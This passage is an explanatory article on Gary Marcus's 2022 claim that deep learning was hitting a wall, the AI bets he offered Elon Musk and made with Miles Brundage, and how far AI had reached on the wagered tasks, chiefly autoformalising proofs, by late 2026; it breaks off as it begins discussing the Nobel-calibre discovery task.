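# Gary Marcus's public AI bets and the dispute over his prediction record

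## Marcus's claim that deep learning is hitting a wall

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and one of the best-known critics of the methods behind current artificial intelligence. He wrote *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a book on how minds represent rules and relationships, and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Since 2022 he has also expressed his scepticism in ways that other people can check, by offering wagers to Elon Musk, making a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and publishing yearly lists of predictions. People disagree about how well he has done, and much of the disagreement goes back to an essay in which he claimed that deep learning was hitting a wall.

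Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network consists of simple, connected numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit the examples. A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system that learns from text to predict what comes next; developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving a model by using more data, parameters (the connection strengths) and computing power. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, this combination can take many forms and no single vision dominates, an ambiguity that later complicates the dispute. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), Marcus means AI that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability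 comparable to or beyond a human's.

### The 2022 essay

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. The article opens with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. He took this as typical of a technique that recognises patterns well and works where rough results are enough, but fails on unusual cases where a mistake could kill someone.

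His main target was scaling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had reported "scaling laws" for language models. A model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, fell along a smooth curve as the model, its training data or the computing power used to train it grew. Loss (L) fell with compute (C) roughly as L ∝ C^(−0.05). Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% requires ten times as much again. OpenAI and others concluded that larger models would keep getting better.

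Marcus objected to the inference on two grounds. First, the curve measures how well a model predicts words, and he held that this is different from "genuine comprehension", which nobody had shown to scale. Second, he called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever". They were lines drawn through past results, without the kind of theory that explains why and where a law like gravity holds. He compared them to Moore's law, the trend in computer-chip production that lasted for decades and then arguably began to slow. As evidence, he cited research at DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 LLM, had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper had found that greater size made such models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He concluded that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing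 returns".

Marcus instead proposed a hybrid of deep learning and symbol manipulation. Symbols are codes that stand for things, and a program can apply general procedures to them, as algebra does with x and y, even in cases it hasn't met before. His main example was NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time, so memorised moves are of little use. In a competition at the end of 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus gave four reasons for combining the two approaches: much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form; deep learning struggled even with arithmetic; symbols were better at complex reasoning, representing parts and wholes, querying databases and formal verification; and neural networks are black boxes, which a hybrid might make a little easier to understand.

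Readers have taken the essay to mean at least three things: that progress in AI was about to stop, that making models bigger would bring diminishing gains, or that making them bigger would never by itself yield reliable reasoning or AGI. The title alone suggests the first reading, but the text does not support it. Marcus closes by saying he feels "some optimism about AI" for the first time in 40 years, and he praises DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold2 as hybrids that worked. He hedged the claim about diminishing gains with "may" and "perhaps". He stated the third claim without hedging, writing that deep learning would prove "only a tiny part of what we need to build" for trustworthy AI. In a later interview in Communications of the ACM, he likewise described the essay as an account of why scaling would not get us to AGI.

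Read fairly, Marcus claimed that deep learning alone is not enough and tentatively forecast diminishing returns. This reading is also the hardest to test, because he gave no date, no measure of reliability and no rule for deciding when a system is no longer "deep learning alone".

### The lists of failures

Marcus had been offering more concrete evidence since January 2020, when he published easy questions that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, got wrong. He called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in the idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from data, and judged that the experiment had so far failed. He wrote that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

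GPT-3 could answer most of those questions. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, then compiled fifteen problems that GPT-3 failed. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and cannot smell the result. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. Marcus and Davis concluded that more data made for more fluent language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". GPT-4, released in March 2023, got most of the fifteen right.

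In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the next versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would quickly fix its flaws, just as later GPT models had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus granted in his newsletter that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying fault, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away. He argued that larger stores of word sequences help a pattern-matcher without giving it any understanding, so anyone who tries can still break it. Assuming GPT-4 would have much the same architecture with more data, he offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access, would need no more than a day to find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

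Alexander declined the bet because he thought Marcus would obviously win. He agreed that GPT-4 would make some errors, but disputed the inference from "this model fails" to "this kind of model will always fail". GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. Alexander's figure for the human brain, which he himself called irresponsible, was a hundred trillion. If reasoning improves with each increase in size, the failures of a model a thousand times smaller than a brain are weak evidence about what a brain-sized one would do, and Marcus could name no specific kind of problem that such models would never solve. Alexander also tried the questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Small children reason badly, but nobody concludes that their brains lack what reasoning requires. Perhaps pattern-matching develops into world models when there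 is enough of it.

Alexander did not claim to know this was true, and put the probability near 50%. He ended the post with forecasts, including a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model built on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He also gave a 66% chance that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from deep learning without a paradigm shift towards the neurosymbolic systems Marcus favours.

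Marcus and Alexander were each right about something different. The corrected examples count against any claim that "these systems cannot do this" and support Alexander's expectation that particular flaws go away. They do not refute the claim that new flaws can always be found, but that claim is very weak. It is true of every imperfect system, people included, and would stay true if the error rate fell from one in two to one in a million. The important measure is how often a model fails on new questions of a kind chosen beforehand, which a hand-picked list of failures cannot show. Retesting on the same list does not quite show it either, since published questions may end up in training data. On the one point where Marcus did discuss rates, he conceded that they had improved.

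The pattern recurred in February 2025. Marcus had reported mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to a series of requests and described AGI as a madness of crowds. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, noticed that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd gave similar requests to o1, which was available for $20 a month, and found none of the errors Marcus had reported. o1 included all fifty US states in a table of population, area and median household income, where GPT-4o had left out several. It also added a column for population density and counted the vowels in the states' names, although Marcus's vowel request had been about Canadian provinces.

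The test was one person trying a handful of prompts, and Todd acknowledged that the tables probably still contained some mistakes and that Marcus was right that AI agents did not yet work well. It is weak evidence of how well o1 performs but a stronger criticism of Marcus's method, because it shows that he drew a conclusion about where the technology was heading from a model that was no longer the best one on sale.

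### What happened to progress and to scaling

If the essay meant that progress would stop, it was quickly proved wrong. As a reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out to him, GPT-4 arrived a year after the essay, and it was a significant advance on GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI tracks capabilities with an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change around April 2024. A later Epoch AI study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

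The size of these numbers is open to dispute. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, as temperature does in degrees Celsius, so neither "hitting the wall" nor "improving exponentially" rests on a firm scale. This is a reason to distrust the word "twice", but it doesn't support the claim that progress stopped.

Marcus has a better case when he argues that scaling brings diminishing returns. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a believer in scale, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Other people in the industry made similar remarks. Marcus counts these remarks as confirmation, and in the Communications of the ACM interview he took credit for the phrase "diminishing returns" itself. Many users also found GPT-5,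 which OpenAI released in August 2025, a smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But GPT-5 is a poor test of pure scaling because it combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model and sent each request to one or the other, rather than simply using a larger network.

The main change was the arrival of reasoning models. After pretraining, developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model works through problems at length and the kinds of working that lead to correct answers are strengthened. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) shows how much this stage can add. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.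 The firms measure loss on different data and ran the tests in different set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is not small on this scale.

Marcus's oldest objection was that predicting words is the wrong measure of intelligence. These figures show that it was a poor measure for these models, though perhaps not in the way he expected. It understated their progress, because their capabilities rose while their word-prediction scores stayed the same.

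Later data cast doubt on the plateau itself. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree on why. Whatever the explanation, pretraining was still yielding gains. It may have disappointed in 2024 and 2025 mainly because spending on reinforcement learning produced larger gains at the time.

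The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The doubling is uncertain, as the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

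The other source is Jared Kaplan, lead author of the scaling laws that Marcus attacked and now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Vladimir Nesov noted in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the largest Claude models may well have used more. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

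This looks like a major concession to Marcus, and it does count against anyone who thought that size alone explained progress, but algorithmic progress is hard to separate from scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as needing less training compute for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design, but added that the main value of model design was probably to make larger amounts of compute usable at all. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes the related point that many innovations help little or not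 at all in small training runs but a lot in big ones.

Cleaner data, better optimisers and reinforcement learning are all part of deep learning, not the symbol manipulation that Marcus said the field would have to return to. The evidence suggests fairly strongly that scaling alone was not enough, but it leaves open whether deep learning was. Marcus treats these as nearly the same question in his essay, which was easy to do in 2022, when the leading approach was to build bigger versions of the same models.

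### The argument over vindication

Marcus replies that the missing ingredient did arrive, as symbolic code outside the neural network. In April 2026, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* described a large IF-THEN structure at the core of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. The structure had 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop that he said the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. Anthropic wrote it that way, he argued, because a pure LLM is too erratic to trust when a pattern has to be right. He put AlphaFold, AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and the code interpreters attached to chatbots in the same category. A month later, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in Claude Code, and called its success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". *Levent Alpöge has solved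 the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) similarly stressed how heavily the proof relied on human guidance and on Lean, a symbolic system for checking proofs.

Marcus has at least been consistent, although some critics call this a retreat from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to "LLMs need tools". In a 2018 paper he wrote that the field should not abandon deep learning but see it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many", and in the 2022 essay he explicitly called for a hybrid. He is also right that he had real opponents. He reports in Nautilus that Hinton compared symbols to the aether, the substance that physicists once wrongly thought carried light, and told European leaders that more investment in symbol-manipulating methods would be "a huge mistake". Marcus (2026) expects people to forget that anyone ever argued this way.

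The more serious reply is that connectionists, who advocate neural networks, intended for networks to use symbolic tools. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun made this case in answer to Marcus in 2022. They wrote that their tradition never denied that intelligent systems manipulate symbols, and held that a network can learn to do so without engineers building in the ability. People learn algebra and use calculators, which doesn't imply that the brain contains a calculator. On this view, Claude Code works because a trained network has learned to read a request, write a program, run it and interpret the error message, while the surrounding code passes messages back and forth, as ordinary software does. The idea also predates Marcus's essay, since OpenAI had a code-writing model, Codex, in 2021.

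Both positions have some merit, but Marcus uses the word "neurosymbolic" too broadly. Every deployed AI system runs inside conventional software full of IF-THEN rules. If that were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, GPT-3 behind a web page would have qualified, and no commercial success could have counted against him. His case is stronger under a narrower definition. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites an experiment on robots solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces in the right order. A system that paired a neural network with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural model. It also succeeded 78% of the time on a four-block version it had never seen, which the neural models failed to complete, and it used nearly a hundred times less energy. The symbolic component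 does the planning in that system, as Marcus called for in his 2022 essay, whereas in Claude Code the neural network does most of the planning and uses symbolic tools to carry it out.

His four reasons for hybrids hold up unevenly by the same standard. Tools supply the exact arithmetic, database queries and formal checks that he said networks lacked. But they do nothing about the black box problem, because the network that decides which tool to use is as opaque as before.

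An experiment could settle part of this by running Claude Code's unchanged software with an LLM from 2022, and a 2026 model without tools. If the old model did nearly as well in Claude Code as the new one, the symbolic code would deserve most of the credit, which would support Marcus. It seems much more likely that the old model would do badly, and that the new one without tools would lose accuracy on long calculations but keep most of its ability to reason. That result would count against the claim that Marcus has been completely vindicated, but it would fit the milder view that reliable systems need both LLMs and symbolic code.

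## The offers to Elon Musk and the bet with Miles Brundage

Unlike his 2022 essay, Marcus's wagers have a deadline, a list of things AI would have to do and a rule for deciding who was right. He began offering them within three months of the essay. Musk never accepted one, but Brundage accepted a bet on terms that forecasters thought were bad for him.

### The offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022 Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. A day later Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The letter brought up Musk's record on self-driving cars, which in 2015 he had said were two years away. It also argued that rare and unexpected situations would hold back AI in general as they had held back the cars. Since "AGI" is a vague term, Marcus named five things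 that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. He adapted them from work he had done with Ernest Davis for the forecasting site Metaculus, and put them in order from the easiest for most people to those that take real expertise:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what conflicts and motivations they have.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, going beyond the literal text.
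3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by interacting with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, and turn them into a symbolic form that a program can verify.

Musk would win if AI from any developer could do at least three of the five tasks in 2029. Marcus would win if it could do two or fewer, on the reasoning that one or two successes would not show general intelligence.

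Vivek Wadhwa, a writer on technology, matched the $100,000, and other experts brought the total to $500,000 within days, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, a site for public wagers with charitable stakes, offered to host the bet. Marcus told VentureBeat (2022) that he would welcome a public debate "with or without cash on the line", but Musk did not reply.

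*Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Metaculus forecasters thought Musk would probably win. Alexander added that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by taking Musk's place. Musk's silence is still weak evidence about what he believed. As Wadhwa and Marcus noted, half a million dollars is very little to him, so he had almost nothing to gain from winning and risked some embarrassment if he lost.

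In June 2024 Marcus tightened the offer by adding to the letter that a single system must do the three things, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The condition fits the purpose of the list, but it was not in the 2022 wording, and anyone who had accepted the original offer could fairly have objected. It may not make the bet much harder for a challenger in practice. Interpreting a film, writing code and translating proofs would probably have required three different programs in 2022, but one current model can at least attempt all three.

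By then Marcus had made Musk a second, quite different offer. In April 2024, Musk guessed in a conversation on X that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that this was sooner than he had previously forecast. Marcus offered to bet $1 million that Musk was wrong, then told him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that Damion Hankejh, an investor and chief executive, had proposed raising the stake to $10 million. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no answer.

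This time Marcus thought Musk was right to stay away. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus took the claim to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. He and Hankejh would have needed only one example of such work that the best people could do and AI couldn't, and he supposed there were hundreds or perhaps millions. Musk could have won the 2022 bet even if AI failed two of the five tasks, but a single failure would have lost him the 2024 bet. Marcus would have won, since 2025 ended without any such system, but he deserves only modest credit for doubting a claim that strong.

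Musk made a similar forecast on 31 August 2026, writing that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, called this the old prediction with the date quietly moved back, and said he had offered Musk a million dollars both times and got no response. The new forecast differs from the old one in leaving out work that involves "shaping atoms". Marcus and Musk have no bet on either forecast. If the new one came true, Brundage would easily win his own bet, which has the same deadline and also leaves out physical work.

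### The terms of the Brundage bet

Miles Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and left in October 2024 to do independent policy research. He expects rapid progress in AI by default but is not sure that it is desirable. On 30 December 2024 he and Marcus published their terms. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

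1. Watch a new mainstream film without help from reviews, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and how their conflicts and motivations changed.
2. Read new mainstream novels, also without reviews, and reliably answer questions of the same sort, including about things that an ordinary reader would infer.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.
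4. Pick up the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles within it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without making up any cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, under the same conditions as in the Musk letter.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, again with little or no human involvement.
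9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form suitable for symbolic verification.

Four of the five 2029 predictions are on this list, with a deadline two years earlier. The fifth, about a cook, is missing because Marcus and Brundage left out anything that requires physical action. They did this partly so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Most of the other tasks come from a list that Marcus wrote in April 2024 to explain why Musk should not take the million-dollar bet.

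If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges decides, and both men must agree on its members. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone and may take months to decide.

Two further conditions favour Brundage. First, a single unmodified system need not complete all the tasks. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring to each task is acceptable, because nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay without ever having seen a film. Second, the terms concern what is feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task that no company has attempted, perhaps because there is no money in it, can therefore still count in Brundage's favour.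 This rule is fair, but the judges may have to decide whether a book that nobody has asked an AI to write would have been good enough for a Pulitzer.

They have since amended two of the tasks. The biographies and obituaries must now match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. They narrowed the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Davis, who had devised it. It now uses only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that a reader can trace back to those libraries within a still-undecided number of extra pages. AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

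### What the odds imply

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. He breaks even on average if his probability of winning, p, satisfies p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000, which gives p = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. If he were 95% sure of winning, he could expect to gain $900, and if he were 80% sure, he could expect to lose $2,400.

Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks. If the tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 89% to give him a 91% chance of winning. They are plainly not equally likely, since tasks 7, 8 and 9 demand work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Brundage needs at least one of these three even if AI can do the other seven.

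If the other seven were certain, each of the three would need a chance of about 55%, assuming they were independent. If the other seven had a 95% chance each, the figure for the three would rise to about 73%, because Brundage would sometimes need two or all of them. The three probably aren't independent, since a system that can write a great novel can probably write a great screenplay. This hurts Brundage, because having three chances helps him less if they tend to succeed or fail together.

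| Chance of each of the seven other tasks | Chance needed for each of tasks 7, 8 and 9 |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 55% |
| 95% | about 73% |

In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. With a 17% chance, Brundage would lose about $16,000 on average. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that more than two of the 2029 predictions would be proven wrong before 2030, although the question as titled does not require a single system to disprove them. The forecasters evidently expected AI to advance quickly but doubted it would manage eight of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2027.

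The ten-to-one odds show only that Marcus put Brundage's chance of winning below 91%, the level under which Marcus's side of the bet makes money on average. They don't show that he lacked confidence, since the bet was worth accepting whether he put that chance at 85% or 1%. He and Brundage later added a note explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, which gives a rough idea of how far off he thought solving eight was.

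The odds would normally be stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's, since Brundage ought to be at least 91% sure of winning to accept them. But both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who directs the $22,000. If Brundage wins, he still gives away his $20,000, but to a charity of his choice. Compared with simply making the donations, he still stands to lose ten times what he might gain, so his break-even probability is still 91%. However, the less he prefers his own charity to one Marcus would pick, the less he has at stake. If he thought the two equally good, he would have no financial reason to care about the odds. Both men's reputations are still at stake, and they say they made the bet to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions.

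### Objections to the terms

Many readers thought that Marcus had got too good a deal. One commented under the announcement that tasks 7, 8 and 9 verge on superintelligence, since hardly anyone can do them, and that a system could be smarter than the average person and still fail all three. Alexander similarly complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025) that Marcus's public statements all sound as if modern AI is mostly hype, yet the bet is about Nobel-calibre discoveries and Pulitzer-quality books. He worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but fall just short of writing the book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists, even though most people would have given progress that fast only about a 5% chance.

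The example doesn't quite work, because Marcus needs AI to fail at three tasks. AI could fail at both the book and the screenplay, and Brundage would still win if it did the other eight tasks, including the discovery. The wider complaint is sound, though. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They do not say that seven would be evidence against it. It would be odd if they did, because a system that did tasks 1 to 6 and task 10 could do much that Marcus has doubted. A win for Brundage would therefore damage Marcus's general position much more than a win for Marcus would support it.

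The terms offered to Musk have a different weakness. A reader of Marcus's letter pointed out that AGI might exist before any robot was dexterous enough to cook, so the kitchen test could end up measuring dexterity. Musk could have lost on that test and still won the bet, but he would have needed three of the other four. The Brundage bet avoids this problem by excluding physical tasks.

The same reader asked whether the 10,000 lines of code had to be right at the first attempt. Probably no human programmer could do that without testing and fixing the code along the way, so if this were required, a machine could be far better than any person and still fail. Neither set of terms specifies whether it is required, or how difficult the program should be. Another reader pointed out that an operating-system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of Substack, the newsletter platform, and that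 10,000 lines in one language can hold far more logic than in another.

Another issue is how often AI has to succeed. A reader who wanted to join the bet on Marcus's side complained that it was open to cherry-picking, because any system might produce one legal brief without an invented case. The word "reliably" appears in the tasks on novels and code but not in the one on briefs. For tasks 7 to 9, it may be fair to require only one success, since Marcus had described them in April 2024 as things that some of the most skilled humans do "at least occasionally".

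Only the mathematics task has a sample size and a pass mark, and the pass mark is strict. A system that got 95% of such papers right would have only a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20, and a system would need to get about 97% right to have an even chance. The amendment made the papers easier but left little room for error. Similar rules for the briefs and the code would have removed much of the doubt about what counts as a pass.

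"Calibre" is harder to define. One reader suggested mixing AI-written books with prize-winning ones that the judges had not read, and asking them to tell the two apart. That could work for books and screenplays, but science is harder to judge because it often takes years to see that a discovery has changed a field, and the judges will have perhaps months. "Little or no human involvement" also needs interpreting, since the terms allow ten person-weeks of effort. Presumably people may spend that time setting up the system but not improving its prose.

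Nearly all of this is left to the judges' discretion, which works well for small ambiguities. When a reader asked about films that leave a point open, Marcus, who is not a judge, replied that if he were one, he would accept "hard to say" with considerations on each side as a great answer. But discretion also means that much depends on who the judges are, and the published terms name none. Judges already seem necessary, because in September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero", and someone with a looser idea of "reliably" might disagree.

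## Where the wagered tasks stand in late 2026

In a post on 2 September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" without assessing the ten individually. As examples of what people can do and machines can't, he said that people can avoid making things up and that the best of them can write Pulitzer-worthy novels. The first example matters for several tasks, since a film summary, an obituary or a legal brief fails if it contains inventions. Neither example concerns mathematics, where AI has come closest to completing a task and where most of the evidence is newer than Marcus's post.

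### Translating published proofs

Mathematicians call the kind of translation in task 10 autoformalisation, and they usually check the result with a program called Lean. It is different from proving new theorems, which got most of the attention in 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with formal proofs that cost a few hundred dollars per problem. This is impressive for open problems, but the success rate is under 3%, and the amended wager requires 20 out of 20.

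The two jobs also differ in what a computer can check. For a new theorem, people can write the formal statement in advance and accept any proof from the AI that passes Lean's check. For a published paper, the AI has to write the statement as well, and Lean cannot check whether it means the same as the original. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious Lean version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

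Lean would at least reject any proof of that statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper is a more dangerous mistake, because Lean will accept a proof of it. According to Xena, OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to running the wager's test in *Paper2Lean*. They gave 20 research papers to a system of AI agents. One agent split each paper into definitions, lemmas and theorems and recorded which depended on which. Others wrote each statement in Lean, compared it with the original, repaired it and looked for a proof. All 20 projects compiled with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 items faithful. In one of the faulty items,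 the system had assumed key facts that it was supposed to prove.

The faulty items came from seven papers, so only 13 of the 20 would pass if every item had to be right. The papers were also all in mathematical optimisation, and the researchers had first built a supporting library for that field. On the other hand, the agents ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, which is no longer among OpenAI's best models, and the experts later repaired every fault they had found. The wager allows ten person-weeks of effort, but Marcus and Brundage do not say whether people may use any of it for corrections.

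In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of faithfulness by having experts write the formal statements. The AI then had to translate the proofs, often building definitions and lemmas that Lean's main library lacked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of 341 tasks, or 82%, and 59 tasks were not completed by any of the nine models. But the researchers capped spending at $200 per task, whereas the wager allows about $1 million, or $50,000 for each of 20 papers. They also deliberately chose material outside the library, while the amended wager limits how far a paper may go beyond it. The 59 failures are therefore weaker evidence against Brundage than they look.

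The speed of change matters as much as any one score. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) described formalising much of a topology textbook for about $100 in subscription fees, mainly by having a script repeatedly send a coding agent the same short prompt. The models sometimes wrote special cases in place of general theorems. By April, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive et al., 2026) had reported a complete formalisation of the book's general topology chapters in another proof system. People occasionally redirected the agents but wrote none of the code.

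In May, Rammal, Patel and colleagues at Meta released a large formal library meant to cover 26 textbooks, but it was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In early September, just after Marcus's post, Anthropic announced that its agents had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November the agents could do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages.

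Individual mathematicians can now formalise long papers too. Armstrong's *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) lists several long papers and theorems formalised with collaborators in two to three weeks, including a 145-page paper that took about 36 hours. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) recalls that the same job was far from trivial in February. In November, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor published *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, which gives basic prompts for formalising any paper under 150 pages that relies only on its own contents and Lean's main library. This task is very close to the condition in the amended wager.

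These mathematicians mostly formalised work in their own fields, but the wager requires papers from different areas. Still, if a person supervised each paper for two full days, 20 papers would take eight working weeks, which is within the limit.

The terms don't cover published proofs that contain mistakes. Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 papers while formalising the classification, and the agents in *Beyond the Library* (2026) found a gap in a published computer-science proof. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the judges would have to decide whether a repaired version counts as a translation. A strict judge could also insist on seeing 20 out of 20. Even so, task 10 looks met in substance, and Marcus's "approximately zero" is now hardest to defend on this task.

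### A Nobel-calibre discovery

Task 9 requires paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries made with little or no human involvement. "Calibre" presumably refers to importance, so a judge should not rule out the year's best candidates just because they are in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize.

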